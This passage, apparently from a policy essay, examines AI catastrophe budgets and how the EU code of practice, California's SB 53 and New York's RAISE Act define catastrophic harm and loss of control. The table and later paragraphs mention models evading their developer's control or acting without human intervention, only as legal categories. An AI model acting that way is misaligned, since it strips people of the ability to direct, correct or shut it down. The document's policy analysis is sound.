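The budget's small size is more revealing. Four in ten respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey saw at least a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe before 2050. Suppose an official puts the chance at 5 percent and thinks good testing could remove one-thousandth of the risk. That reduction would be worth $5 billion (0.05 × 0.001 × $100 trillion), or about $200 million a year until 2050, seven times the request.

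The people who set the budget may not accept the 5 percent, or may doubt that testing would help. Most likely, nobody did the calculation, because officials usually start from last year's figure and ask how much more they can defend. In their foreword to the survey report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner describe agreement that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. The $28 million request is an attempt to fix that, but it is much smaller than the respondents' estimates of risk would justify.

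### What the laws count as a catastrophe

Laws have to be more exact than strategy documents, because a company must be able to tell whether a rule applies to it. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July, and California's SB 53 became law in September.

| Rule | Size of harm | Where AI acts without control |
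|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No figure | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | A model acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it |

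The European code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models and can affect the public or the market on a large scale. Companies that sign the code must assess loss of control even if nobody has yet been hurt.

The AI Act called for a code, so officials had to produce one whatever they believed. Inertia therefore explains why the code exists, but not why its short list of risks includes loss of control. Expert influence explains that at least in part. Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio, who has warned the UN Security Council and the US Senate about AI, chaired one of their working groups. The Commission accepted their list, which shows that it found the risk credible enough to regulate, but not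 how likely it thought the risk was. Signing is voluntary, which also made it politically easier for the Commission to accept a demanding text.

California's threshold is 200,000 times lower than the 10 million deaths in the 2026 survey. A legislator who voted for SB 53 might have been thinking of a cyberattack on a hospital network. The law also covers help with biological weapons, and neither threat requires AGI. But the law lists a model that evades control as a separate cause of catastrophe, which means its drafters thought a machine, and not only a person using one, could be responsible for mass deaths.

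Neither rivalry with China nor industrial policy explains why the law passed. Both were reasons not to pass it, since opponents often cited competition with China and most of the companies it regulates are based in California. Lobbying could explain it, because safety groups campaigned for the bill. Legislators may also have passed it as insurance against a risk they were unsure about, because it mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Basumallik and colleagues describe both states' laws as transparency requirements. Such requirements burden companies much less than a limit on what they may build.

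In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. He may have become more worried in between, but the simpler explanation is that the second bill required less. Signing SB 1047, over the objections of some of the state's largest companies, would have been much better evidence that he took the danger seriously.

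New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Lawmakers had agreed to change it to follow California's law more closely, so the two laws are less independent than they look.
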